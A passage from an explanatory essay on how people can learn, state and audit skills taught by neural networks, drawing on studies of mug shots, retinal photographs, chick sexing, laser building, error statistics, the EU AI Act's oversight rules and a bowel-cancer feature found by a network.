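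Ludwig and Mullainathan mainly studied how judges in Mecklenburg County, North Carolina, decide whom to jail before trial. They trained a network to predict the decision from the defendant's mug shot alone, and it reached an AUC of 0.625. The network predicts what judges do, so its success does not imply that anyone can read dangerousness from a face. The researchers wanted to know which features of the mug shots it used.

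In the first attempt to teach people, each participant saw 50 pairs of real mug shots and guessed which defendant in each pair the judge had jailed. The two defendants were of the same sex and race and of similar age. Participants saw the right answer after each guess and earned five cents if they were correct. They guessed correctly 51.4% of the time over the last 40 pairs, which is a statistically significant improvement over chance but too small to be of practical use. Any two real faces differ in dozens of ways that have nothing to do with the judge's decision, and 50 examples did not help people find the differences that were relevant.

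The researchers then built artificial pairs by "morphing". They began by training two programs against each other, one making fake mug shots and the other trying to tell them from real ones, until the fakes looked convincing. This gave them something like a map of possible mug shots, on which neighbouring points look alike. From a random point on the map, they moved in small steps in whatever direction most increased or decreased the predicted chance of jail. In one example, they turned a face into two similar versions with predicted chances of 13% and 41%, compared with an average detention rate of 23%. (When they changed the pixels directly, without the map, the result stopped looking like a face.)

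The method was first checked on faces morphed by age. People who weren't told what the difference was picked the older face 97.8% of the time, and 81.5% of their descriptions mentioned age or hair colour.

Next, 54 people each worked through 50 pairs of faces morphed to differ in their predicted chance of jail, again with feedback. They started close to guessing and reached 67% accuracy after 30 pairs. When the researchers asked what differed between the faces, nearly 40% of them mentioned how well groomed the person looked. To find a second trait, the researchers retrained the predictor on jailed and released defendants matched for grooming, so that it could no longer use grooming. They showed new morphs to 52 other people, and about 22% of the comments described a heavy or full face.

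The researchers needed to check whether these names described something real, because people can see patterns where there are none. Three assistants who did not know the study's findings sorted the comments into categories. Then hundreds of people who had not seen the morphs rated real mug shots on a nine-point scale, for grooming or for heaviness of face. Both ratings were related to the network's predictions and to the judges' decisions. Judges jailed the best-groomed quarter of defendants 5.5 percentage points less often than the worst-groomed quarter, and the heaviest-faced quarter 7 points less often than the lightest-faced.

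It is less clear how much of the network's ability these names capture. Forecasting judges' decisions from the two traits alone gives an AUC of 0.553. Adding everything else the researchers measured, including sex, age, skin tone, apparent trustworthiness and people's own guesses, raises it to 0.601, not far below the network's 0.625. But these measures together explain only 27% of the variation in the network's predictions. Someone who used them would forecast judges' decisions nearly as well as the network, but would often disagree with it about particular defendants.

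One person's rating of how "well-groomed" someone looks is also unreliable. The correlation between two people's grooming ratings of the same photograph was only 0.14. The researchers got a usable measure by averaging about eleven ratings for each photograph in their test set.

The gap between 51.4% on real faces and 67% on morphed ones doesn't show that morphing teaches the skill, because the two groups were answering different questions. Answers about real faces were scored against judges' decisions, which are inconsistent enough that even the network would get many pairs wrong. Answers about morphed faces were scored against the network's own predictions, so the network would score 100%. The researchers also built a large difference in predicted risk into the morphed pairs and removed most of the irrelevant differences. Ludwig and Mullainathan describe no test in which people who had trained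 on morphs went back to real mug shots, so we don't know whether the training would have helped there.

Fifteen staff at a public defender's office and a legal aid society also judged real pairs of faces. They forecast the judges' decisions about as well as the network did on the same faces. They seem to have relied on different information from the network, since combining their guesses with its predictions gave a better forecast than either alone. When asked what mattered in a defendant's appearance, a few mentioned grooming and one mentioned something like a heavy face. The names therefore gave experienced people information that most of them had not put into words, and perhaps had not noticed.

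### From words to skill in photographs of the eye

A photograph of the retina, at the back of the eye, shows a pale disc, where the optic nerve leaves the eye, and the blood vessels that branch out from the disc. Neural networks can tell from such a photograph whether the patient is a man or a woman, which eye doctors can't do and don't need to. This makes the task useful for studying what people can learn from a network, because the learners start with no skill and patient records give the correct answers.

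Delavari, Ozturan and colleagues (2023), in *Artificial intelligence, explainability, and the scientific method*, wrote down the features they thought a network was using, tested them, and only then taught them to people. They trained the network on about 3,300 photographs, looked at which parts of an image influenced its answers, and used software to alter photographs to look more male or more female to the network. The "male" versions gained a more prominent disc and thick tubes that resembled blood vessels. From these pictures the researchers drew up 14 hypotheses, each about something a computer could measure, such as the number of branches in the vessels.

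Nine of the 14 differences showed up in a set of 100 new photographs. The researchers tested those nine on 400 more and confirmed five. Men's vessels were longer in total, had more branches and branching points, and covered more of the upper part of the retina on the side nearest the temple. The area around the disc was also darker in men.

The researchers then recruited 26 ophthalmologists and 31 people who had never worked with such images. In each of 100 pairs, everyone tried to pick the man's eye from one man's and one woman's. They then had about 15 minutes of training, with a short illustrated presentation on the differences and 50 practice pairs with feedback. In a second test of 100 pairs without feedback, the ophthalmologists' accuracy rose from 51.6% to 65.9% and the novices' from 52.0% to 66.2%, so the doctors' experience with retinas had given them no advantage.

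An AUC measures how often a judge would pick the man's eye from a random pair, so a score of 66% corresponds to an AUC of about 0.66. The network's AUC was 0.658 on one set of test photographs and 0.728 on another. Delavari and colleagues consider this consistent with people having adopted all the knowledge that the researchers had drawn from the network. But two judges can score equally well by using different cues. People also saw the patients' true sex during practice, so they may have learned things that the network had not. No one in the study received only the explanation or only the practice, so we can't tell which one people learned from.

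The explanation may not have been enough, according to a rough calculation. In the 400 photographs, the largest of the five differences was in the number of branching points. Men averaged 349 and women 333, a gap of 0.3 standard deviations. If the counts follow a bell curve, someone who counted the points perfectly and always chose the eye with more would be right on about 58% of pairs. The best combination of all five differences would give about 65% even if they were independent of one another, which they can't be, since vessels with more branches also have more branching points. The learners reached 66% by eye. Either their test photographs showed the differences more clearly than these 400 did, or they had learned something from practice that was not among the five statements.

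Oddly, the ophthalmologists got 74% of pairs right during training and the novices 80%, but both groups fell to 66% in the test that followed. The practice pairs may have been easier, or people may have relied on the feedback.

Dieck, Ibarra and colleagues had tried something similar, with less success, in *Factors in Color Fundus Photographs That Can Be Used by Humans* (2020). They covered small patches of each photograph to see which ones changed their network's answer, which drew their attention to the vessels near the disc. They found that the angles between the vessels differ between men and women, and taught the angle easiest to see in an online tutorial. After the tutorial and 50 practice images with feedback, 210 people judged 50 new images. They averaged 54%, while the network scored 82.9%.

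Dieck and colleagues' task was harder than choosing between two eyes, because people saw one image at a time. Under the usual assumptions, a person who gets 66% of pairs right would get about 61% of single images right, so the different format explains part of the gap between the two studies. Dieck and colleagues also report that the best participants scored around 70%, but luck could explain those scores. If all 210 participants had the same 54% chance of getting each image right, we would expect three or four of them to reach 70%.

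Researchers have done better by leaving the judging to a computer. Yamashita, Asaoka and colleagues (2026), in *Association between fundus sex index and hypertension, diabetes mellitus, and smoking*, use a formula that combines 42 measurements, including the angles of the vessels, the shape of the disc and the colour of the retina at nine places. It scores 80.4% in people over 40. (They call this accuracy, but their methods section describes it as an AUC.)

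| Who or what judged | Score |
|---|---|
| People with a tutorial and practice, one image at a time (Dieck and colleagues) | 54% correct |
| People with an explanation and practice, in pairs (Delavari and colleagues) | 66% correct |
| Network trained on about 3,300 images (Delavari and colleagues) | AUC 0.66 and 0.73 |
| Formula with 42 measurements (Yamashita and colleagues) | 80.4% |
| Networks trained on about 170,000 and 1.8 million images, cited by Delavari and colleagues | AUC 0.93 and 0.97 |

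The photographs and patients differ from row to row, so the table gives only a rough ranking. People can put a large part of this skill into words, since every measurement in the formula has a name and anyone with the software can repeat it. But no doctor could weigh 42 numbers by looking at a photograph. In chick sexing, a location and a few words were enough to teach most of the distinction. Here the known differences are small and a matter of degree, and people who learn about them still judge much worse than a computer that measures them.

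### How to test whether someone has stated a skill

These studies suggest a general test. Train a learner and measure their accuracy on new cases. Ask them to write down what they are going by. Give that rule to fresh people who have had no training, let them apply it to new cases without feedback, and compare their accuracy with the learner's. A third group, with no rule, shows how well people do by common sense. If the learner scores L, the people with the rule score R and the people without it score B, then the share of the skill that the learner has stated is

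(R − B) / (L − B).

With a learner at 80%, rule-followers at 65% and untrained people at 50%, the learner has stated half of the skill.

The fresh people must not get feedback, because they would then start to acquire the tacit skill themselves. Both retinal studies gave people an explanation followed by practice with the answers, so neither measures how much the words alone conveyed. Biederman and Shiffrar's experiment comes closest to doing so, since the novices had only the sheet. But with the professionals as the learners, the formula gives about 200% for the share of the skill that the sheet conveyed, because the pictures lacked much of what the professionals normally rely on. The learners therefore have to be tested in conditions where they can use the whole skill.

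It should also compare answers case by case. In the mug-shot study, the traits predicted judges' decisions nearly as well as the network did but explained little of the variation in the network's predictions. Comparing accuracy alone would have missed this.

If the fresh people fail, the rule may be wrong or incomplete, or it may use a word such as "well-groomed" that different people apply differently. Failure would not show that the skill can't be put into words, since another attempt to state it might do better. If they succeed, the rule works, but the learner may still have been using some other cue, because people often misreport their own reasons.

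Spangher, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Verifiable, Articulable, and Tacit Components of Preference*, make a similar comparison using language models instead of people. The models predict human preferences in 42 tasks, such as which papers win prizes or which jokes get the most votes. One model learns from the texts themselves, and another learns only from each text's scores on a list of checks and stated criteria, such as whether a paper compares its method with appropriate alternatives. They estimate that the checks and criteria together account for at least 85% of the predictable preference in programming, mathematics, journalism and law, and for 61% to 85% in humour, creative writing and peer review.

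A longer search might have found better criteria, so Spangher and colleagues try to estimate the value of the ones they missed. Their programs proposed criteria over many rounds. If the last rounds mostly repeat earlier criteria, few are probably left to find, much as an ecologist who keeps catching tagged fish concludes that most fish in the pond are tagged. This works only if valuable criteria are not especially hard to propose, though the researchers allow some margin for exceptions. They also say that the remaining gap need not be tacit knowledge in the philosophers' sense. Their results concern what language models can put into words for other language models, and nobody has yet run the equivalent experiment with people taught by a model.

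### Learning by visiting

A skill can also spread among people who never manage to put it into words. The best-known study, *The TEA Set* (Collins, 1974), follows physicists trying to build a new kind of laser. In 1970, a Canadian defence laboratory had announced a gas laser that worked at atmospheric pressure. At that pressure, the electric current tends to jump across the gas in a single spark instead of spreading evenly. The equipment was not expensive, and someone who had already built the simplest version could build another in a few days. Collins chose the case partly because he could easily tell whether the knowledge had been passed on by whether the laser worked.

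Laboratories that had only written instructions could not get the laser to work. They succeeded after they visited, hosted or talked at length with people who already had one working. In Physics Today's *Harry Collins on acquiring and using scientific knowledge*, Collins describes one reason. Someone working from the circuit diagram would naturally put the heavy capacitor on the bench, which made the wire to the top electrode too long for the laser to work. Someone who had visited another laboratory would build a metal frame to hold the capacitor close to the electrode.

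Collins argued in 1974 that all knowledge rests partly on tacit rules, which may be impossible to state even in principle. The capacitor example doesn't support the idea that such rules may be impossible to state, because this one can be put into words as "keep that wire short". The builders who left it out had not realised that anyone needed to be told.

*Tacit Knowledge, Trust and the Q of Sapphire* (Collins, 2001) describes a later case in which a skill took longer to pass on. For about 20 years, physicists in Moscow had reported that sapphire crystals ring for an extraordinarily long time after being set vibrating. They put the quality factor, a measure of this ringing, at 400 million, while nobody in the West had measured more than about 50 million. A team from Glasgow spent a week in Moscow in 1998, and a Russian physicist then worked in Glasgow for a week, but neither visit produced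 a high reading. The Russian physicist returned the next summer, and after another week's work they measured more than 100 million. One of the Glasgow team later repeated the result at Stanford, with an American crystal and no Russian present.

Collins gives several reasons why visiting an expert can teach people things that reading a paper doesn't. The expert may be keeping a trick secret, or the journal may have had no room for it. The expert and the visitor may be worrying about different details, so the expert doesn't know what to explain and the visitor doesn't know what to ask. Some things are easy to point at but hard to describe. The expert may also do something important out of habit, and the visitor may copy it without either of them noticing.

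Visits pass on confidence as well as skill. The Glasgow physicists became convinced that the Russian results were real after a few days in Moscow, without seeing a high reading. They stayed convinced through three weeks of failure with a crystal the Russian physicist had left them, which turned out to be worse than he had said. Measurements eventually showed that they were right to trust him, but an apprentice can come to trust a mistaken teacher in the same way.

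### Examples as the teacher

A set of examples can partly replace a visit to an expert. It can show things that are hard to describe and convey a pattern that nobody has noticed, as an expert can pass on a habit without noticing it. Researchers have taught pathologists to see a tumour feature this way, using image patches that a network had grouped together. A set is also easy to copy, so learners in different countries can study the same cases.

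In the mug-shot study, people learned almost nothing from fifty real pairs with correct answers, because too many irrelevant things varied. Examples work better when someone has arranged them so that the important difference stands out, or has told the learner where to look. The chick-sexing sheet did both, with a location, a few words and four small drawings. Pictures can also leave out part of the skill. A photograph of a chick, for example, can't show how the bead changes shape under the sexer's thumbs.

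Learners also can't ask questions of a set of examples. If the learner and the people who made the set are focusing on different details, neither side will find out. Access to the model helps, because the learner can change a case and see whether the model's answer changes, as Go professionals did with free programs.

### Errors along a chain of teachers

When one learner teaches the next, small copying errors can add up. Suppose a model sorts cases into two groups, and its first pupil agrees with it on 95% of them. That pupil teaches a second, who agrees with the first on 95%, and so on. If the errors are independent, the second pupil will agree with the model whenever both copied correctly or both made an error, since the two errors cancel out. That is 0.95 × 0.95 + 0.05 × 0.05, or 90.5%. In general, if each pupil agrees with their own teacher on a share *a* of cases, the agreement with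 the model after *n* steps is

½ + ½(2*a* − 1)ⁿ.

With *a* at 95%, this falls to about 80% after five steps and 67% after ten. With more steps it approaches 50%, where the last pupil's answers carry no information about what the model would have said. Each teacher would have seen a pupil who agreed with them 95% of the time, and might reasonably have thought the lessons were working.

The real loss could be smaller or larger. If a teacher's errors are random, a pupil who sees several hundred of the teacher's answers can average the errors out and match the model more closely than the teacher does. A misunderstanding is more dangerous because it produces consistent errors. If a teacher treats every blurred image as diseased, the pupil will learn to do the same, and may add a misunderstanding of their own.

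Chick sexers could avoid this because any of them could open up a bird they were unsure about and check its sex. The technique for the sapphire measurement passed from Moscow to Glasgow to Stanford, and the physicists in each place could tell from the reading whether they had learned it. Learners who can only compare their work with the previous learner's have no such check.

Where ground truth is hard to get or missing, a shared reference set can partly substitute for it. Every pupil learns from the same cases with the model's original answers, so even the tenth is one copying step away from the model instead of ten. In the example above, the tenth pupil would still agree with the model on 95% of cases, and any two pupils would agree with each other on about 90% if their errors were independent. A reference set can also settle what a vague word means. If raters had an agreed photograph for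 each of the nine points on a grooming scale, they would probably agree much more often than the raters in the mug-shot study did.

The people who maintain the reference set should test new teachers on cases held back from practice before those teachers take on pupils, because someone who has practised on the same pictures for years may just remember the answers. The maintainers will also need to add cases when the cameras or the patients change. The set only stops people from drifting away from the model's answers, so if some of those answers are wrong, it will preserve the errors too.

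## Can the skill be audited?

Anyone deciding how far to trust a learner will want to know how often the learner is right and which cues they use. These questions need different audits, because people can do well for a bad reason. For example, a learner who judges chick photographs by their brightness will pass any test made with the same camera and lamps as her training pictures, but she will start to fail when the hatchery changes the lamps. Measuring her performance would reveal the problem only after the change, while finding out which cue she uses could reveal it beforehand.

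### Measuring performance

A performance audit needs cases the learner has never seen, with ground truth for each. The test should also be blind, meaning that the learner does not see the model's opinion and whoever establishes the ground truth does not see the learner's answers. For example, a pathologist who knows that a colleague suspected cancer may look harder for it.

The auditor also has to keep the test cases secret. *Discrimination in the Age of Algorithms* (Kleinberg, Ludwig and colleagues, 2019) illustrates this with Netflix's contest for the best prediction program. Netflix withheld the data that decided the winner, because teams could otherwise have tried huge numbers of programs until one happened to fit. A person who retakes the same test until she passes has a similar advantage.

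The percentage of right answers mixes up sensitivity, which is how well a person can tell two kinds of case apart, with bias, which is how readily she gives one answer when unsure. (Doctors often use "sensitivity" for the share of sick patients that a test detects, which depends on both.) Let H be the share of diseased eyes that a reader calls diseased, and F the share of healthy eyes that she calls diseased. Psychologists convert each share into a position on a bell curve, written z, so that 50% becomes 0, 84% becomes about 1 and 16% becomes about −1. Then

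sensitivity: d′ = z(H) − z(F)

bias: c = −½ (z(H) + z(F))

A positive c means the reader is reluctant to say "diseased". The three invented readers below all have a d′ of 2 and work in a clinic where 10% of eyes are diseased.

| Reader | Diseased eyes called diseased | Healthy eyes called diseased | Bias (c) | Right answers in the clinic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Balanced | 84.1% | 15.9% | 0 | 84% |
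| Quick to say "diseased" | 93.3% | 30.9% | −0.5 | 72% |
| Slow to say "diseased" | 69.1% | 6.7% | +0.5 | 91% |

The slow reader gets the most answers right, but she is no better at reading eyes than the others, and she misses nearly a third of the disease. An auditor who measures sensitivity and bias separately can also choose the right remedy. Low sensitivity calls for more training, but telling a learner to say "diseased" less often may be enough to correct a bias. Learners taught by a model may well need that instruction, because a practice set with equal numbers of diseased and healthy eyes teaches them to expect far more disease than they will see in a clinic.

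Auditors can also ask learners how sure they are of each answer. If a learner's confidence rises and falls with her accuracy, it can help others decide which of her judgements to check, even if she can't explain them. Suppose two learners each get 80 of 100 cases right. One says she is 80% sure every time, which is accurate on average but doesn't show which cases to check. The other says she is 90% sure of 60 cases, and gets 54 of them right, and 65% sure of the remaining 40, and gets 26 right. If a hospital sends those 40 cases to a second reader, they will include 14 of her 20 errors. Forty of the first learner's cases, chosen at random, would include about eight.

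Without ground truth, auditors often fall back on inter-rater agreement, usually corrected for chance. The common measure, kappa, is

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement).

If two readers each call 10% of eyes diseased, they will agree on 82% of eyes by chance. If they actually agree on 86%, kappa is 0.04/0.18, or about 0.22, which is low. Readers who agree often can still be wrong, because they may make the same mistakes. But when two readers give different answers to a yes-or-no question, one of them must be wrong. So if they disagree on 14% of cases, an auditor can conclude that their average error rate is at least 7% without knowing any of the right answers.

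### How many cases are enough?

Suppose a learner makes no errors in a test of n cases. If her true error rate is p and her errors are independent, the chance of this is (1 − p)ⁿ. The largest error rate that would still produce a clean result at least 5% of the time is about 3/n, when p is small. Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995), in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, recommend the 3/n formula, for any n above 30, to surgeons who have not yet seen a particular complication.

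A test of 300 cases with no errors therefore supports a claim, with 95% confidence, that the error rate is below 1%. Supporting a claim that it is below 0.01% takes 30,000 cases with no errors. If the learner spends a minute on each case, the smaller test takes five hours and the larger one takes 500 hours, or more than 12 working weeks. The stricter limit may be needed for a system that handles a million cases a day, since even an error rate of 0.01% would mean 100 errors a day.

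Good learners will often fail such a test. Someone with a true error rate of 0.5%, half the 1% limit, has a 22% chance of getting through 300 cases without a mistake. An auditor who allows one mistake needs about 474 cases to support the same limit.

The result also applies only to the mix of cases in the test. If a dangerous type makes up one case in 1,000, a random sample of 300 has about a 26% chance of including one. A chick sexer could pass without seeing any of the rare types that take years to learn. To put a 1% upper limit on the error rate for such a type, the auditor needs 300 cases of it, which would mean drawing about 300,000 cases at random. Collecting rare cases deliberately and scoring them separately takes far less work.

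Testing a network takes as many cases as testing a person, and establishing the ground truth takes as much work. But the network can give its 30,000 answers with little human labour, and the result holds for every identical copy. Ten human learners would need ten separate tests, or 5,000 hours in total, and they might tire or become careless before they finished.

### Why asking is not enough

In a 1977 paper, the psychologists Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson gave well-known reasons to distrust people's explanations of their own judgments, so asking a learner what cues she uses may not reveal them. In one of their studies, shoppers chose the best of four pairs of stockings laid out in a row. The pairs were identical, but people picked the one on the far right almost four times as often as the one on the far left. No one mentioned position as a reason, and when the researchers asked about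 it directly, nearly everyone denied that it had mattered.

In a 2005 experiment on "choice blindness", Petter Johansson, Lars Hall and colleagues showed people pairs of photographs and asked which face they found more attractive. Sometimes the experimenter used sleight of hand to hand them the photograph they had rejected, then asked why they had chosen it. People missed most of the swaps and explained the choice anyway. Some praised details that only the rejected face had, such as earrings, which could not have been their reason for choosing the other face.

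The experiments show that people can give a sincere and fluent explanation that is wrong, and may not be able to tell when they are doing so. But neither experiment tested a trained skill, and people choosing between identical stockings have no good reason to give. Chick sexers who said "round" and "pointy", by contrast, were describing the right feature. An auditor should therefore treat a learner's explanation as a hypothesis, which she can test by giving the stated rule to untrained people or by changing the cases.

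Courts face the same difficulty. Kleinberg and colleagues imagine a company that has hired fewer women than men and is accused of discrimination. The company says it values work experience above schooling, and the rejected applicant's lawyers say it invented this reason afterwards. The managers had formed an overall impression of each applicant, so cross-examining them may not settle the dispute even if they answer honestly.

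### Changing the case

Auditors can test whether a learner relies on a cue by changing only that cue. For brightness, they could take 200 chick photographs, brighten 100 at random, and see whether she calls more of the brightened chicks male. If she says "male" for 50% of the unaltered photographs and 65% of the brightened ones, brightness is probably influencing her. But the standard error of that difference is about seven percentage points, so auditors could easily miss a weaker influence.

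The same test is easier to run on a network, because the auditor can show it both versions of all 200 photographs and measure exactly how much each answer changes. A person who sees both versions may remember the first, which is why she sees only one in the test above. Whether testing a network or a person, the auditor has to think of brightness before testing for it.

Psychologists routinely experiment on how people make decisions, although Kleinberg and colleagues write that such experiments are impossible. Experiments on people need more cases and give less precise answers than experiments on a model, and nobody can change one detail of an application and rerun the decision a manager made on it last year.

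The form of the question also affects how much an auditor finds. In *Can you hear me now?*, Lepori and Firestone (2020) studied recordings that a speech-recognition program can transcribe but people reportedly hear as noise. Software makes these recordings by removing every feature of the sound that the program doesn't use. In earlier research, nobody could transcribe them, and the researchers concluded that people couldn't understand them.

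Lepori and Firestone instead played each recording forwards and backwards and asked which version contained English. People chose correctly 70.6% of the time, and 63.8% in a repeat of the experiment. They also did better than chance at picking the missing last word of a familiar phrase (67.6%) and the answer to a spoken sum (64.6%). Similarly, some patients with damage to the visual parts of the brain say they can't see a line in front of them but can correctly answer whether it is horizontal or vertical.

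A forced-choice test can detect knowledge that people's reports miss. To report something, a person has to feel sure enough to speak and also find the words. When she must choose between two answers, even a faint impression makes her more likely to pick the right one, and over many trials the auditor can see that she is right more often than chance.

As with the retinal photographs, choosing between two recordings is easier than judging one. When Lepori and Firestone played single recordings, people correctly labelled 63.0% of the forward ones and 61.5% of the backward ones, which corresponds to a sensitivity (d′) of about 0.62 with almost no bias. Someone with that sensitivity should get about 67% of pairs right, which lies between the two scores for pairs. The higher score in the first pair experiment therefore doesn't show that people knew more there.

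Forced-choice tests can show that a learner detects a cue she says she can't see, but not that she uses it. A doctor might be able to say which of two photographs is brighter without letting brightness affect her diagnosis. To find out whether she relies on brightness, the auditor has to change it while she does her ordinary work.

### Is tested accuracy enough?

Some ethicists think auditors of medical AI should care mostly about performance. Doctors prescribed aspirin for pain for nearly a century before anyone knew how it worked, and they still aren't sure how lithium steadies mood. Doctors have also harmed patients by trusting mistaken theories. Surgeons long removed far more tissue than necessary from women with breast cancer because they believed this would stop the disease returning, and it took clinical trials to show they were wrong. On this view, regulators should approve a system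 for the specific tasks it has performed accurately in tests, much as they approve a drug for particular conditions. Requiring an explanation could lead to more deaths if explainable systems are less accurate.

The same reasoning would let a hospital rely on a model-taught doctor who can't say what she sees. *Transparency in Algorithmic and Human Decision-Making* (Zerilli, Knott and colleagues, 2018) supports it with a different argument. A British parliamentary committee had proposed that nobody should deploy an AI system with a substantial effect on people's lives unless it could fully explain its decisions. Zerilli and colleagues object that this is a double standard, because judges and loan officers can't meet it either. When people explain a decision, they give a few reasons, often composed afterwards, and don't describe the mental process that produced it. The paper supports a right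 to explanations of AI decisions, but of this everyday kind.

A well-known case from hospital records shows how performance tests can fail. A network trained to predict which pneumonia patients would die rated those with asthma as safer than average. Asthmatics in the records did die less often, but only because hospitals sent them straight to intensive care. A hospital that used the ratings to decide who could go home would have endangered them. Testing the network on more records from the same hospitals would not have exposed the problem, since asthmatics died less often in those records too.

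Defenders of performance testing reply that the network was accurate on the question its data could be used to answer, and that the hospital should test it on the decision it will guide. They are right, but such a trial could harm patients before it produced a result. Examining what the network relies on can reveal the danger sooner. If a doctor had absorbed the same pattern from the network's examples, the pattern might be harder to find, because she might report only that the patient didn't look very ill.

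Hill, in *Against the Double Standard Argument in AI Ethics*, accepts that people are opaque but denies that their opacity is equivalent to AI's. Human minds developed slowly in similar surroundings, so the hidden parts of our decisions are fairly stable, similar from person to person, and safe from extremes such as deciding to turn the universe into paper clips. AI systems differ widely, change quickly, and may discriminate, and conceal it, in new ways. A model-taught learner falls between these cases. She has a human's common sense and might reject an absurd result, but the cue she learned from the network lacks the long history that makes Hill comfortable with human opacity. Her judgement on the taught task should therefore be checked more than an ordinary colleague's, at least until she has a track record.

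### What people lose when knowledge leaves the network

Whether knowledge is in a network or in a person matters a great deal for auditing. Kleinberg and colleagues argue that discrimination should be easier to prove when an algorithm made the decision than when a person did. An investigator can examine the data the algorithm learned from and the goal its builders gave it, and can test how its answer would change if one feature of the applicant were different. None of this requires reading the code, which would not reveal what a complex program will do.

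A network stored in January will behave the same way in June. An auditor can give a copy to a second auditor, rerun it on a disputed case, and study its activations, as researchers did when they searched AlphaZero for chess concepts. A human learner keeps learning and forgets some of what she knew, so nobody can go back and test her as she was in January. If she makes a systematic mistake, her trainer can only give her more examples and test her again.

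A doctor who has learned a skill from a neural network can answer questions about each decision, which may make her seem easier to audit than she is. If her answers are guesses about how she decided, a hospital that replaces the network with her can't rely on her explanations, and it can no longer inspect the decision-maker's internal workings as it could with the network.

The network's advantages depend on someone keeping records. Kleinberg and colleagues warn that without rules requiring companies to store their algorithms and training data, discrimination could become harder to detect than it is now. Some systems are retrained so often that no copy survives of the version that made a given decision. Outsiders who can only send questions to a company's model also can't inspect its internals.

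The network still exists after a doctor has learned from it, so a hospital could keep a frozen copy, use it to make altered cases, and look closely at those where its answers differ from the doctor's. This would restore some of the ability to audit the skill that is lost when a person learns it. But it would not directly show the auditor which cue the doctor uses, because she may have learned a different one from the same examples.

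Auditors can also look for one kind of harm, unjustified differences in how decisions treat groups, without knowing which cues anyone uses. *Measuring disparate impact in human and machine decisions* (Jung, Corbett-Davies and colleagues, 2026) proposes a measure of these differences that works for both people and machines. It would flag hiring that favours one group over similarly qualified members of another, whatever the intention. It could therefore catch a recruiter who had learned a harmful cue from a model, provided that the cue affected the groups being compared and the auditor had a sound measure of qualifications.

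### Is a reliable chick sexer entitled to her claim?

Philosophers have argued over a similar question about knowledge in general, and the chick sexer is a stock example. Under the simplest form of reliabilism, a true belief counts as knowledge if a reliable process produced it, whether or not the person can defend it. A chick sexer who is right 98% of the time therefore knows that a chick is male when she correctly judges it to be, even if she cannot explain her judgment and does not know how reliable she is.

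Robert Brandom, an American philosopher, accepts that people can sometimes know things they can't justify, but denies that reliability can replace reasons. Calling a chick sexer reliable means being willing to reason from "she says it's male" to "it's male". Someone has to make that inference and take responsibility for it, even if the sexer can't. Brandom thinks a few people could have such knowledge, but only within a community that otherwise gives and asks for reasons. A parrot that squawks "red" at red things is also reliable, but it has no belief about colour because it doesn't grasp what follows from something being red.

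Brandom also argues that facts about the world alone don't determine whether someone is reliable. In a standard example, a man looks at a real barn in a county full of convincing barn fronts with nothing behind them. He can't reliably tell real barns from fakes in that county, but he is reliable across the whole state if almost all the barns elsewhere are real. Whether to judge him by the county or the state depends on who is asking and why.

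Zalabardo (2017) disputes this argument in *Inferentialism and knowledge*. He defends an account on which a belief has to track the truth, and he defines tracking in terms of conditional probabilities. He thinks Brandom's problem doesn't undermine this account. Roughly, tracking on accounts of this kind depends on how likely the sexer is to say "male" if the bird is male, and how likely if it isn't.

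Whichever of them is right about knowledge, an auditor has to decide which birds to test. A sexer who gets 98% right on one breed in good light may do much worse on another breed, just as the man does worse in the county of fake barns. The record should list the kinds of case it covers. The hatchery manager can then give the reason that the sexer can't, namely that she has been right about birds like this one 98% of the time. On Brandom's account, that is enough for the manager to rely on her claim.

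### What Article 14 asks of overseers

The European Union's AI Act makes some of these demands law. Article 14 requires providers to design "high-risk" systems, such as those that companies use to screen job applicants, so that people can oversee them effectively. As far as is appropriate and proportionate, the overseers must be able to understand what the system can and can't do, and to monitor it for anomalies and unexpected performance. They must also be able to interpret its output correctly, watch for their own tendency to rely on it too much, override it and stop it.

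These obligations do not apply yet. Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) reports that an amending law has moved their start date for stand-alone systems from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027. For systems built into products that EU safety law already regulates, the start date is 2 August 2028, according to Lewis Silkin's *Council of the EU gives AI Omnibus final green light* (2026).

Article 14 concerns the overseer's understanding of the system and doesn't require her to explain her own judgement. A person trained to sense when a model goes wrong could be good at spotting anomalies, and a blind test could measure how good. She would also need to know the system's limits, which this training alone may not teach her. For certain systems that identify people remotely from their faces or other bodily features, the article generally requires at least two competent people to confirm a match separately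 before anyone acts on it. Overseers who trained on the same examples may make the same mistakes, so their separate checks may not be independent.

Article 86 could still cause trouble if an overseer can't explain her reasons. It gives people significantly harmed by certain high-risk decisions a right to a clear explanation of the AI system's role and the main elements of the decision. If the overseer adjusted the result because something looked wrong, but can't say what, her employer will struggle to provide that explanation.

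## Can science build on a feature that people have only learned to see?

A good record can be enough for an employer to rely on someone who can't explain her judgements, but scientists need more before they can build on a finding. They have to look for it in other patients, learn where predictions based on it fail, and work out what causes it. A feature of bowel cancer shows how much of this work scientists can do with a trained eye. One team found the feature with a neural network and used examples to teach people to recognise it. Around the same time, a group of pathologists independently defined a very similar feature in words.

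### Two hundred groups of patches

After surgeons remove a bowel tumour, a pathologist examines thin, stained slices of it under a microscope. The findings help doctors decide who needs chemotherapy. The decision is hardest in stage II, when the cancer has not reached the lymph nodes and only a small share of patients benefit. *Interpretable survival prediction for colorectal cancer using deep learning* (Wulczyn, Steiner and colleagues, 2021) describes a network that predicts survival from the slides of patients with stage II or stage III cancer (in stage III, the cancer has reached the nodes). The study used 3,652 cases from the Medical University of Graz in Austria. The network received each patient's slides and survival record, but no information about which features to use. In two further groups of patients from Graz, its AUC for five-year survival was 0.70 and 0.69.

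Risk factors that doctors already record, such as the tumour's depth and its spread to lymph nodes, explained only 18% of the variation in the network's scores. Wulczyn and Liu (2023) recall in *Learning from deep learning* that common techniques for interpreting networks gave no clear insight into the rest. The researchers therefore cut the slides into patches about half a millimetre wide. They used a second network, trained on everyday photographs to judge how alike two pictures are, to sort 100,000 patches into 200 groups. The share of a patient's tumour that fell into each group explained 73% of the variation in scores in one set of patients and 80% in the other.

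One group of patches had an average risk score of 2.76, while the next highest had 0.97. Pathologists who looked at the patches in the first group saw small clusters of abnormal cancer cells next to a substantial amount of fat, and the researchers named this pattern the tumour-adipose feature. A computer's count of these patches predicted survival (AUC 0.66) almost as well as the whole network did (AUC 0.68).

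The feature therefore had a description from the start, unlike a skill that people cannot put into words. But the description didn't specify how close to the fat the cancer cells had to be, or how much fat there had to be, so it could not settle borderline cases.

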